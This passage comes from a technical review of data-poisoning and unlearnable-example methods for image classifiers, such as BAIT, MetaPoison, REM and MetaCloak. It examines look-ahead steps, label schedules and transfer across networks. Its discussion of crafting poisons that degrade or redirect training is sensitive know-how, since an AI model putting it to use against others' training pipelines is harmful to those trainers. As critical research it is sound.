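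MetaPoison also differs from the method in the theorem. Its surrogates train on clean images and then take two steps on poisoned ones, so it simulates a very short run on the poison instead of the end of a long one. Shaban and colleagues compared these two approaches on the character task. A one-step run gave 96.6% accuracy, slightly below the 97.7% from differentiating through the last step of a 50-step run.

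Their other results resemble MetaPoison's ablation. In one task, half of the training labels for a digit classifier were wrong, and the outer problem was to learn which examples to ignore. Test accuracy was 87.50% when they differentiated through one step, 88.05% with five and 88.33% with all 100. Most of the benefit came from the first few additional steps, even though the small-$K$ gradient never led to an exact solution.

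### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied methods that tune a network's learning rate by simulating some training and measuring the loss at the end. Even with 100 simulated steps, these methods produced learning rates several orders of magnitude too small, which is a reason to be more cautious about the look-ahead.

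A short look-ahead can mislead because immediate progress can conflict with eventual progress. If the loss is shaped like a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, training on small random batches makes the weights bounce between the sides. A lower learning rate reduces the bouncing at once, so the loss falls, but the weights then move too slowly along the floor to get far. Wu and colleagues proved for a simple quadratic loss that looking one step ahead is optimal if there is no noise or if the loss is equally steep in all directions. Neither condition usually holds for neural networks.

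The one-weight model has no noise and only one direction, so its errors have a different cause. A learning rate affects how training reaches the minimum, but a perturbation also moves the minimum. Poisoning could therefore suffer from short-horizon errors even where learning-rate tuning would not.

MetaPoison's results were flat between two and nine look-ahead steps, but this range is too short to show whether it has short-horizon bias. The networks in its main experiments trained for 80,000 steps (200 epochs of 400 batches), and Wu and colleagues still found a severe bias with a look-ahead of 100 steps. A longer look-ahead could be much better, or the staggered surrogates could already compensate for most of the problem by testing the poison at many points in training.

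Huang and colleagues offer two further arguments for stopping early. Numerical errors can build up over a long simulation, and a more exact gradient for one training run may encourage overfitting to that run. Another reviewer thought that limiting the number of steps helped the poison generalise. The published ablation doesn't support this, because twelve steps did no worse than two, but it used the full ensemble, and the claim is still plausible with one surrogate.

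### The crafting loss is a poor gauge

The outer loss on the surrogates can be a misleading measure of when the perturbations are finished. In the test with poisoned frogs and an aeroplane target, Huang and colleagues saved the poisoned images at intervals during crafting and trained 20 new networks on each saved version. The loss on the surrogates fell quickly for about 25 updates and then levelled off, but the effect on new networks kept growing for all 200 updates.

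A protector who stopped when the loss levelled off would have released much weaker poison. The main MetaPoison experiments stopped after 60 updates, so their success rates may understate what the method can do. The poison probably keeps getting stronger after the loss levels off because small pushes add up over a full training run, which a two-step look-ahead can't show. The reliable test is to train new networks on saved perturbations, but this takes far more computation than reading the loss.

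For BAIT, Li and colleagues instead tracked the surrogate's accuracy, which rose on perturbed images and eventually fell towards chance on clean ones. This is more informative than MetaPoison's loss because BAIT is supposed to make these two accuracies diverge. If both had stayed high, the surrogate would still have been recognising what the images showed.

The curve still describes a network that was trained while the patterns were being crafted, whereas a trainer's network is trained only on the finished patterns. The surrogate also uses a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the rate in Li and colleagues' standard evaluation, so it may lose its pretrained features more easily than the trainer's network would. This could partly explain its falling accuracy on clean images. The better evidence is that newly fine-tuned networks also ended up close to chance on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues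 don't report how the results for new networks changed during crafting, so we don't know whether 90 epochs were too few or more than necessary.

### Why one step and one surrogate may be enough for BAIT

BAIT uses the two settings that failed in MetaPoison, one look-ahead step and one surrogate. Li and colleagues report no ablation of either. They average their results over five random seeds but don't give the spread, so it is hard to judge how much the protection varies from run to run.

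One step is enough for BAIT, probably because its patterns affect the outer loss directly and can lower it even if the weights stay fixed. MetaPoison's poison can affect the loss only through the weights, which two steps barely change.

*MetaCloak* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) shares this feature and is one of the sources of BAIT's look-ahead. It perturbs photographs of a person to stop others from fine-tuning an image generator to produce fake pictures of that person. The outer problem raises the generator's error on the perturbed photographs themselves, so the perturbations affect that error directly. The method looks one step ahead and uses a first-order approximation, which discards second derivatives. The response of the weights to the perturbations is a second derivative, so only the direct effect should remain.

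MetaCloak works anyway. After the generator was fine-tuned on unprotected photographs, a face detector found faces in its pictures with an average confidence of 0.903. With protected photographs, confidence fell to 0.432, even though the trainer blurred and cropped them first. Evidently, a perturbation with a direct effect can succeed without an accurate gradient through the training step.

The theory is less encouraging. Let $g$ be the direct part of the gradient, $h$ the part through the weights over a whole training run, and $h_K$ the same part over the last $K$ steps. One of the conditions that Shaban and colleagues need to prove that truncation leads to an exact solution is

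$$g \cdot (g + h + h_K) \ge c\,\|g\|^2$$

for some positive constant $c$. In words, the effect through the weights must not work too strongly against the direct effect. The condition always holds in MetaPoison, where $g$ is zero. It can fail in BAIT, and Shaban and colleagues constructed a problem in which truncation then never reaches a solution.

In the one-weight model, the look-ahead can mislead if the outer input is also $1 + d$. Full training always makes the output for this input equal to 1, so no choice of $d$ brings it closer to 2, and the true gradient is zero. But with a trained surrogate and one look-ahead step, the direct part of the gradient is −1 and the part through the weights is only +0.1. The protector would keep increasing $d$, and each round of training would cancel the gain.

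BAIT has some protection against this because its surrogate keeps training on the updated patterns. This exposes changes that work only while the weights stay fixed, though it doesn't correct the gradient. If training had cancelled every improvement, the surrogate would never have come to rely on the patterns, and its accuracy on clean images would not have collapsed.

A single surrogate is also less risky for BAIT. MetaPoison's surrogates have to represent networks with unknown random weights, whereas BAIT's main test uses a trainer who starts from the same ImageNet weights as the surrogate. BAIT's ten CIFAR-10 patterns contain a fiftieth as many values as 500 separately poisoned images, which leaves less room for overfitting, and each pattern has to work on pictures from many classes rather than one target. Li and colleagues found that the patterns still worked against a ResNet-18 that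 started from random weights, holding it to 10.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they can't depend closely on the ImageNet weights.

MetaCloak leaves open whether more surrogates would help. It keeps five surrogates at different stages of fine-tuning and picks one at random for each update. Liu, Fan and colleagues say a single surrogate overfits to one course of training, but they cite MetaPoison for this. In their ablation, the look-ahead and the pool together lowered the face detector's confidence from 0.879 to 0.787. Crafting the perturbations under random blurring and cropping lowered it to 0.515, and combining all three lowered it to 0.432. In this test, where the trainer transformed the photographs, the pool therefore contributed less than the random transformations, and the ablation doesn't separate its effect from that of the look-ahead.

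Running BAIT with zero, one and several look-ahead steps would show whether the look-ahead matters. With zero steps, only the direct effect on the current surrogate would remain. Repeating the test with one, five and 24 surrogates would show whether using multiple surrogates, MetaPoison's main safeguard, adds any benefit.

### Overfitting to the worst case

Even without a look-ahead, perturbations can overfit to the conditions in which the protector crafts them. REM adds its worst-case change, the one that raises the loss most, both when training the surrogate and when updating the protective perturbation. In *Stable Unlearnable Example*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether both uses are necessary.

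The experiments measured the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training on unperturbed images gives 89.51%.

| Change during surrogate training | Change during perturbation updates | Accuracy | Crafting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Worst-case (REM) | 46.72% | 22 hours |
| None | Worst-case | 88.28% | 15 hours |
| Worst-case | None | 37.90% | 6 hours |
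| Worst-case | Random (SEM) | 30.26% | 6 hours |

Almost all of REM's protection came from how it trained the surrogate. Worst-case changes during the perturbation updates weakened the protection and took most of the computing time. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that these changes are too similar, so the perturbation adapts to them and fails under other conditions. Their method, stable error-minimising noise (SEM), replaces the worst-case changes with random ones of the same maximum size.

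*Stable Unlearnable Example* supports this explanation with correlations. During crafting, protection had a correlation of 0.95 with the surrogate's resistance to worst-case changes and, in the published version, −0.58 with the perturbation's own resistance. These figures are weak evidence of cause because they come from successive snapshots of the crafting process, during which many quantities rise or fall together. The ablation is much better evidence because it changes one part of the method at a time.

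Random changes help mainly against adversarial training. Under ordinary training, accuracy was 15.18% with REM and 13.0% with SEM on CIFAR-10, and just under 2% with both on CIFAR-100. SEM's advantage also depends on the trainer's network. On CIFAR-100, an adversarially trained VGG-16, an older design, reached 57.11% with SEM, almost the same as the 57.14% it reached with clean data. REM reduced its accuracy to 48.85%, although REM is supposed to be the less stable method.

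### Unstable tests

A narrow test can make an unreliable method look dependable. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reproduced four targeted attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one condition at a time, averaging over 100 trials with randomly chosen images and networks. Tom Goldstein co-wrote both this benchmark and MetaPoison, so the benchmark is not completely independent, and it did not test MetaPoison.

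Feature collision, the older method that MetaPoison outperformed, succeeded 92% of the time in its original setting. Success fell to 51% when the trainer used a standard optimiser with random crops and flips, and to 7% when the attacker's intended target image was mirrored. It was below 20% when the trainer used a different network design.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also compared attacks on equal terms. With random starting weights and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, feature collision succeeded in 1.33% of trials and Witches' Brew, which uses gradient matching, in 26%. Huang and colleagues reported 40 to 90% for MetaPoison at the same share of poison, but they used two chosen pairs of classes and allowed small colour shifts as well as pixel changes. They checked all the pairs in a smaller experiment and found that their two were about average. However, success varied widely between target images,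 and their main tests used only ten targets per pair.

Another problem with tests on pretrained networks is that several earlier papers pretrained a network on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned it on the same images with poison added. MetaPoison's 100% success rate with known pretrained weights comes from this kind of set-up. For their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead, and three of the four attacks became weaker.

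BAIT's main evaluation avoids these weaknesses. Its networks are pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on other datasets, and it measures accuracy on a whole test set, which doesn't depend on a lucky choice of target. The trainer's settings, especially the learning rate, could still affect the results.

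## Which wrong labels should be used, and does their order matter?

Each CIFAR-10 picture has nine wrong labels that the protector could bind a pattern to, and each CIFAR-100 picture has 99. Li and colleagues choose among them with a three-stage schedule meant to go from easy labels to hard ones. Protection improved with each added stage, but they did not run the comparisons that would show whether the order caused the improvement.

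### BAIT's three stages

The schedule ranks the wrong labels for each picture by the surrogate's logits:

1. In the closest-class stage, the protector picks the wrong label with the highest logit.
2. In the random stage, the protector picks any wrong label at random.
3. In the farthest-class stage, the protector picks the label with the lowest logit.

Suppose a surrogate with five labels produces these logits for a cat picture. The last column gives the loss for each wrong label before any pattern has an effect.

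| Label | Logit | Probability | Loss as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (true) | 3 | 63.6% | – |
| Dog | 2 | 23.4% | 1.45 |
| Deer | 1 | 8.6% | 2.45 |
| Truck | 0 | 3.2% | 3.45 |
| Ship | −1 | 1.2% | 4.45 |

In the closest-class stage, the protector adds the dog pattern to the cat picture and adjusts it to lower the loss for "dog". The pattern has to close a gap of only 1 between the cat and dog logits. In the random stage, the four wrong labels are equally likely, so the average gap is 2.5 and the average loss is 2.95. In the farthest-class stage, the ship pattern has to close a gap of 4.

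Li and colleagues start with the closest class because the surrogate already partly confuses it with the true one. They then add random classes so that the patterns work across many labels, and finish with the farthest class because the pattern then has to push the prediction towards a class unrelated to the image.

The closest-class stage can leave a pattern with little training on some classes. If "dog" is the top wrong label for most cat pictures, those pictures help to train the dog pattern and hardly any other. The ship pattern might be trained mostly on trucks and aeroplanes and rarely on cats. The random stage fixes this, because every pattern eventually appears on pictures from every other class.

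The farthest class may no longer be "semantically unrelated" by the time its stage begins, because the surrogate that ranks the labels gradually stops recognising clean pictures. Once it can't recognise a cat, its logits are a poor guide to which class least resembles one. Li and colleagues don't specify whether they compute the logits on clean or perturbed pictures, but using perturbed pictures would not solve the problem, since the surrogate would then be responding mostly to the pattern. The label with the lowest logit still has the highest loss, so it is the hardest target in that sense, even if it is semantically related to the picture.

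### What adding each stage did

The ablation measured the clean test accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 after fine-tuning on images perturbed with one, two or all three stages.

| Stages used in crafting | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 84.10% | 55.73% | 90.96% |
| Closest | 23.68% | 35.75% | 21.75% |
| Closest, random | 20.60% | 23.94% | 16.58% |
| Closest, random, farthest | 14.40% | 20.77% | 14.37% |

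The closest-class stage provides most of the protection, accounting for 87% of the total fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10, 90% on SVHN and 57% on CIFAR-100. The choice of labels after that stage has a smaller effect on the two ten-class datasets, but it is important for bringing accuracy close to chance.

Which later stage lowers accuracy more depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, the random stage lowered accuracy by 11.8 percentage points and the farthest-class stage by 3.2. On SVHN, the drops were 5.2 and 2.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the farthest-class stage had the larger effect, lowering accuracy by 6.2 points compared with 3.1 for the random stage. The number of classes doesn't fully explain this pattern, since SVHN has only ten. It may still matter on CIFAR-100, where the closest-class rule probably neglects most of the 9,900 mismatched pairs.

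Li and colleagues conclude that each stage contributes and that the three work best together. But the schedules may also differ in length. Each stage lasts 30 epochs (20 on SVHN), and they don't report lengthening the shorter schedules to compensate. If they left stages out, the three CIFAR-10 results come from 30, 60 and 90 epochs of crafting, and some of the improvement could be due to extra training, which also strengthened MetaPoison's poison.

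Variety is another possible explanation, but only for the random stage. That stage draws on every wrong label, so the farthest-class stage adds no new pairs and narrows the choice again. The 6.2-point gain on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from something else, such as harder targets, a longer run or the order of the stages.

The end of the run may also matter more than the rest. The protector releases the patterns from the last update, so the final 30 epochs influence them most directly. A schedule that ends with the hardest targets could therefore do well even if the earlier stages were unnecessary.

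### Is the schedule a curriculum?

Li and colleagues took the idea from curriculum learning, which means presenting training examples in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave it a formal definition. Let $P(z)$ be the distribution of examples that the model should eventually learn from. At stage $\lambda$, which runs from 0 to 1, the model trains on

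$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

where each weight $W_\lambda(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. A sequence of such distributions is a curriculum if it meets two conditions. Its entropy, a measure of variety, must keep increasing, and no example's weight may ever go down. All the weights reach 1 at the end, so the model finishes on the full distribution. Easy examples come first, but they stay when the hard ones arrive.

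We can check BAIT's schedule against this definition by treating the wrong labels for the cat picture as the examples. In the closest-class stage, "dog" has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, so the entropy is zero. In the random stage, all four labels have a weight of 1 and the entropy rises to $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. These two stages form a curriculum, but in the farthest-class stage only "ship" keeps its weight and the entropy falls back to zero, which breaks both conditions. A schedule that followed the definition would stop after the random stage.

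The farthest-class stage helped on all three datasets, but evidence for curricula in Bengio and colleagues' sense supports the first 60 epochs better than the last 30.

Their explanation for why a curriculum might help comes from continuation methods, which solve a smoothed version of a difficult problem first and then gradually remove the smoothing, so that the early solution is a good starting point for later ones. This could also work in BAIT if a pattern that makes a model classify a cat as a dog is a useful starting point for one that also makes it classify a ship as a dog, but nobody has shown that it is.

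Bengio and colleagues also ran the kind of controls that BAIT's ablation lacks. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with easy shapes (squares, circles and equilateral triangles) and then switching to the full range. Test error was lowest when the switch came after 128 of at most 256 epochs. Since the curriculum network had seen more examples, they trained another network on both sets mixed together. It did significantly worse than the best curriculum, and about as well as a network that switched after 16 epochs. Training on the easy shapes alone gave poor results. Neither the additional examples nor the easy ones could therefore explain the whole benefit.

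### When order helps

Later studies added controls and found less consistent benefits. Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, separated the scoring function, which ranks the examples by difficulty, from the pacing function, which sets how quickly the training set grows. On a set of 3,000 pictures of small mammals, easy-first training learned faster and ended with higher accuracy than ordinary training. A random ranking at the same pace did only about as well as ordinary training, so the benefit evidently came from the ranking. They also found that the pace changes which learning rate works best, so a comparison can mislead unless researchers tune the learning rate separately for each schedule.

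Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) ran a much larger comparison in *When Do Curricula Work?*, training over 25,000 networks. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they combined 180 pacing functions with easy-first, hard-first and random orders. Many combinations beat the average ordinary training run, but the best of many ordinary runs would also beat that average. When they gave ordinary training the same number of attempts, no order was significantly better, and the best average on CIFAR-10 came from a random order.

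Easy-first order did help when training was very short. An ordinary run on CIFAR-100 took 35,200 steps, and the benefit appeared at 1,760 steps and grew at 352. At 352 steps, even random order beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from starting with a small training set. Easy-first order also helped by a large margin when between 20% and 80% of the labels were scrambled. But at noise levels of 20% and 60%, the best schedules amounted to leaving out the mislabelled pictures throughout training, so the benefit came from selecting data and had little to do with order.

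To separate the effects of selection and order in language-model pretraining, *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data that three successful curricula had used up to their best point, shuffled it and trained again. The shuffled data beat random sampling from the full dataset, and the ordered data did better still, so both selection and order contributed. However, for the later training of language models on deductive reasoning, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found that curricula had no consistent advantage over random sampling with a fixed training budget.

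Reversing the order can reduce accuracy even when the normal order doesn't improve it. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) divided training images into five bins by difficulty and changed only the order of the bins. Easy-first order did not clearly improve a ResNet-18's accuracy, but fully reversing the order noticeably reduced it. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) also found that hard-first order often harmed performance, with total exposure to each example held equal. Sampling the same mixture throughout gave similar average performance to easy-first order in some cases but did worse on the hardest examples. So if BAIT did worse with its stages reversed, that alone would not show that its schedule is better than having no order.

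These results apply only loosely to BAIT, because they concern the order in which a classifier sees its examples, whereas BAIT orders the targets for a set of patterns while the surrogate is also changing. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur's findings still make it risky to credit the order with a benefit without testing it, especially as 90 epochs is not a short run by their standards.

There is also a reason to think the farthest-class rule might work well from the start. Hacohen and Weinshall distinguish an example's difficulty for a finished model from its difficulty for the current model. They cite earlier work by Weinshall and colleagues showing that it can help to prefer examples that are easy for the finished model while also preferring examples that are hard for the current one. BAIT's rankings come from the current surrogate, so on this account the farthest class would be a sensible choice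 throughout and the closest class would be questionable.

### Fixed and changing targets

Earlier poisons with wrong labels, such as class-targeted poisons and label-specific DeepConfuse, mostly fixed those labels in advance. Li and colleagues say they change the target labels to make the perturbations more effective, but their ablation has no run with fixed targets.

With a fixed assignment of wrong labels to classes, a picture's content predicts its new label as reliably as the perturbation does, so the network can use both. A follow-up to the relabelling experiment in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* shows this. The perturbations pushed cats towards "frog" and frogs towards "truck". The researchers relabelled each picture with the class its perturbation imitated, then removed the cat pictures, which were the only ones with the new label "frog". The trained network tended to classify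 clean frogs as trucks, so it had learned something about what frogs look like from pictures whose perturbations pointed to trucks.

BAIT's surrogate could not exploit a fixed assignment in this way because it never trains on the mismatched images, but the patterns could. If cats were always paired with the dog pattern, that pattern would only have to make the surrogate classify cats as dogs, perhaps by altering features that ships and trucks don't have. Changing the targets forces each pattern to work on many kinds of image. This seems to me a stronger argument for BAIT's schedule than the analogy with a curriculum.

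GUE also changes its targets, but in effect it uses BAIT's farthest-class rule throughout, because the wrong label with the highest loss is the one with the lowest logit. Against the pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it did about as well as BAIT with the closest-class stage alone. This result can't replace a test of BAIT with the farthest-class rule throughout, because the two methods differ in too many other ways. It shows only that a method can start with the hardest label and still make progress.

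Some wrong labels may be harder to induce regardless of the picture. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) tested targeted poisoning of a model that learns from both labelled and unlabelled images. It ran the attack once for each of the 1,600 pairings of 40 source images with 40 target images, each set containing four images from each of ten classes. The attack succeeded 85% of the time when the desired label was "bird" or "cat", but only 25% of the time when it was "horse". If BAIT's patterns vary as much, an average over the test set could hide classes with much weaker protection. A rule that gave more updates to the weakest patterns might then help more than one based on each picture's logits.

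### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A fair test would give every schedule the same 90 epochs on CIFAR-10 and change only the choice of wrong labels.

| Schedule | What a comparison with BAIT's schedule would test |
|---|---|
| Farthest, random, closest | Whether reversing the order does harm |
| Random, closest, farthest | Whether it is enough to end with the farthest class |
| All three rules mixed from the start | Whether order matters when the mixture is the same |
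| Random throughout | Whether ranking the labels is necessary |
| Closest throughout | Whether a longer run explains the gains |
| Farthest throughout | Whether the easier stages are necessary |
| One fixed wrong label per class | Whether the targets have to change |

*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) uses a similar design for language models, comparing forward, reversed and random order with the same data, objective and training budget. In BAIT, moving a stage also changes which labels it selects, because the rankings depend on the surrogate's current state, and the closest class in epoch 5 may not be the closest in epoch 80. The protector could avoid this by ranking the labels once, with a separate network fine-tuned on clean images, and using that ranking in every schedule.

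According to *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), studies of curricula rarely separate the effect of order from the effect of information that the optimiser carries over from earlier training. In BAIT, Adam's running averages of past gradients carry over from each stage to the next. Running the main schedules with and without resetting Adam between stages would show whether this carry-over matters.

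Five runs per schedule might not be enough to distinguish the 2.2-point gain on SVHN from chance variation. If results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The 6.2-point gain from the farthest-class stage on CIFAR-10 would still be clear.

The most useful single new run would use random labels for all 90 epochs. This schedule has the full variety of targets and the full length of training, but no progression from easy to hard. If accuracy came out near 14.40%, BAIT would not need its three stages. If it stayed near 20.60%, the result with the closest-class and random stages, length and variety would not be enough. The farthest-class and mixed schedules could then show whether the remaining gain came from harder targets or from their order.

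## How well does the protection hold on other models and with partial coverage?

BAIT's best-known result, 14.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, comes from a test in which the surrogate has the same architecture and starting weights as the trainer's network, and every training image is perturbed. Both conditions favour the protector, and someone who posts pictures online can't count on either. BAIT still works fairly well when the trainer picks a different network, but most of the protection disappears if even a tenth of the images are clean.

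### Matched networks

Li and colleagues made patterns for four network designs, using an ImageNet-pretrained network of the same design as the surrogate for each. They fine-tuned all the weights of a pretrained network on the perturbed images and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table shows accuracy on clean test images after fine-tuning on either clean images or BAIT's images.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
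|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.10% → 14.40% | 55.73% → 20.77% | 90.96% → 14.37% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.48% → 14.82% | 60.73% → 28.02% | 92.09% → 18.86% |
| VGG-11 | 88.39% → 22.14% | 63.62% → 26.64% | 93.34% → 17.75% |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.17% → 20.32% | 61.92% → 25.81% | 92.97% → 11.61% |

The protection on SVHN is stronger than it looks from the accuracy figures. About a fifth of the test pictures show the digit 1, so a network that always answered "1" would score almost 20%, and all four networks scored lower than that.

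BAIT's protection is weakest on CIFAR-100, where an accuracy of 20.77% is more than twenty times chance level. BAIT removes 94% of ResNet-18's above-chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 64% on CIFAR-100. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it removes 55%.

BAIT's lead over older methods is also smaller on CIFAR-100. Its closest competitor there is usually 14A, which creates perturbations using CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and their captions. VGG-11 reached 30.58% accuracy with 14A, only four percentage points more than with BAIT.

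Pretraining is a more likely cause than the number of patterns, because BAIT lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 11.21% when the network is pretrained on house numbers instead of photographs of objects. The number of patterns probably isn't the main problem, since class-wise EMN also has to fit a hundred patterns within the 8/255 limit, and it held a randomly initialised network to 3.95% accuracy.

The clean baselines are rather low. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84.10% on clean CIFAR-10 images, about ten points less than Huang, Ma and colleagues got from random starting weights, so the trainer in this test is not using the data as well as it could be used. A more skilful trainer might also get higher accuracy from the perturbed images, or might fine-tune so aggressively that the network lost its pretrained features and relied even more on the patterns.

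Fine-tuning normally makes a network forget much of its earlier task, and Li and colleagues also checked whether BAIT makes this worse. After 60 epochs of fine-tuning, accuracy on ImageNet had fallen by 55.28 percentage points with clean CIFAR-10 images and by 55.35 with BAIT's images. The patterns therefore stop the network from learning the new task without noticeably increasing the harm to the old one. A trainer who discovers the problem can reload the original weights, losing only the time spent on fine-tuning.

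### Networks the protector did not plan for

BAIT works best against networks that start from random weights, although its usual surrogate is pretrained. On CIFAR-10, the four architectures in the table above reached only 10.01% to 10.18% accuracy. The older methods also work well in this setting, but less consistently across architectures. REM, for example, reduced accuracy to 15.18% on ResNet-18 but only to 47.68% on VGG-11.

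The trainer may instead start from weights pretrained on other data. Li and colleagues tested this using patterns generated with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, while the trainers' ResNet-18s were pretrained on smaller datasets.

| Protected data | Trainer's network pretrained on | BAIT | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 20.58% | 27.05% (GUE) |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.75% | 15.55% (GUE) |
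| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 22.89% | 24.77% (REM) |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 11.21% | 16.77% (REM) |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 11.27% | 12.80% (TUE) |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 17.49% | 19.47% (TUE) |

BAIT has the best result in every row, but three of its leads are two points or less, so its main advantage is consistency across datasets. GUE is second-best on CIFAR-10 but lets a network reach 66.93% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and REM is second-best on CIFAR-100 but lets one reach 70.43% on SVHN. A protector who doesn't know the trainer's weights would have trouble choosing among the older methods.

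On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, BAIT is weakest when the pretraining images resemble the protected ones. This is a problem for people protecting their images, because a sensible trainer looks for pretrained weights that suit the task.

Changing the network's design is a harder test. Li and colleagues crafted patterns on a ResNet-18 and tried them on seven other pretrained networks, including three vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information across them, whereas a convolutional network starts by combining neighbouring pixels. BAIT beat the older methods by a clear margin on both kinds. But the transformers were generally less affected by perturbed images, and one still reached over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with TUE and over 80% on CIFAR-100 with GUE. Because the older methods failed this badly, BAIT could beat them clearly without bringing accuracy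 close to chance.

Li and colleagues attribute the resistance to richer pretraining, but the network's architecture could also matter. *SoK* (2026), a review with its own experiments, tested six older methods on three kinds of network and found that they protected least against a small vision transformer. The loss-raising noise from *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* gave no protection against it.

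The protection can work against transformers, however. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that spreads each perturbation over coarse and fine detail. With a ResNet-18 as the surrogate, it held one transformer to 10.87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and another, Swin-T, to 15.52%. With TUE, they reached 26.29% and 49.79%. The first transformer probably started from random weights, since a network of that kind reached only 72.34% on clean data in the same paper. So the protection can work against transformers without strong pretraining, which fits Li and colleagues' explanation.

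In *FUSE*, Cai and colleagues also tested a model with much stronger pretraining, a CLIP model that already classified 79.21% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without any training on that dataset. They fine-tuned only the last part of its image network. Training on clean images raised accuracy to 90.52%, and training on images perturbed with FUSE raised it to 86.24%, which is more than 60% of the improvement from clean images. The older methods gave even weaker protection, with accuracy reaching 90.19% on EMN images.

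Nobody has reported this test for BAIT, which targets pretrained networks more directly than FUSE does. But the starting point of 79.21% shows a limit of any such method. Perturbing the training images can stop a model from improving at a task, but it can't remove an ability the model had before training on them.

### Choosing a surrogate

For BAIT on CIFAR-100, it matters little whether the perturbations are crafted on a pretrained network, even if the trainer is likely to use one. A surrogate that started from random weights protected the images almost as well (22.83%) as a pretrained one (20.77%).

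Wang and colleagues used a different method and a trainer who freezes part of the network, and found that protection depended much more on the surrogate's weights. They tried ten ways of dividing a pretrained surrogate into fixed and trainable blocks. Fixing the earliest layers and the first block while training the other three blocks worked best. The table shows how the resulting perturbations performed on CIFAR-10 when the trainer started from exactly the same ImageNet weights as the surrogate.

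| Blocks the trainer updates, besides the final layer | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10.28% |
| 2 and 3 | 11.54% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 13.76% |
| 3 and 4 | 28.19% |

The 28% quoted for matching weights is the worst of the four cases. In the other three, the protection was about as good as BAIT's. But accuracy rose to 45% or more when the trainer started from different weights, including others trained on ImageNet. The perturbations had adapted to one specific set of weights rather than to what ImageNet training runs have in common.

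BAIT's patterns lost much less protection when the pretrained weights changed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 14.40% with an ImageNet-pretrained network to 20.58% with one pretrained on CIFAR-100, and fell below 14.40% with one pretrained on house numbers.

Two things probably explain the difference. First, BAIT's surrogate trains all its layers at a high learning rate, so its weights soon move away from their initial values and the patterns can't depend on those values for long. Second, the trainer in BAIT's tests also updates every layer, which lets the early layers adapt to the patterns. When the early layers are frozen, a perturbation has to pass through fixed filters, and one tailored to a particular set of filters may not pass through another.

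If this is right, BAIT might also depend on the exact weights when the trainer freezes the early layers. Li and colleagues froze one block at a time and described BAIT as "relatively effective" even when the frozen block was an early one. But the surrogate and the trainer's network both had ImageNet weights. They did not test freezing the early layers of a network with weights that the surrogate had never had.

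### From a generator to one pattern per class

BAIT's generator is an encoder-decoder network. Six convolutional layers shrink the image into a compact representation, eight further blocks process it, and six layers enlarge the result into a perturbation. BAIT then averages the perturbations over all $n_j$ images of class $j$:

$$\delta^j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \in \text{class } j} G(x)$$

Here $G(x)$ is the generator's output for image $x$. Averaging removes whatever differs from picture to picture. If the generator raises a certain pixel value by 8 in three quarters of the frog pictures and lowers it by 8 in the rest, the frog pattern raises that value by only 4. The pattern reaches the full limit only where the generator changes all frog pictures in the same way. Crafting should push the generator towards doing this, because the outer loss depends only on the average.

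Li and colleagues follow earlier methods in training a large generator network to produce just ten patterns. One could instead adjust the patterns' 30,720 values directly. Li and colleagues don't compare the two approaches, so we don't know whether using a generator improves the protection.

Sharing a pattern saves work, because once the frog pattern exists, the protector can add it to a new frog picture of the same size without further optimisation. But the protector has to know the classes in advance. Someone who posts a picture of a kitten doesn't know whether a trainer will label it "cat", "pet" or "animal", or even "sofa" because there is one in the background. Other researchers have designed methods for unknown labels, but BAIT's objective uses the labels at both levels of the optimisation.

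### Larger pictures and a different task

The generator might also be useful for datasets it wasn't trained on, since it can take any picture as input. Li and colleagues optimised BAIT on CIFAR-10 and then protected two datasets with larger pictures. They don't explain how they went from ten training classes to a hundred protected classes, but running the generator on the new pictures and averaging its outputs within each new class would work.

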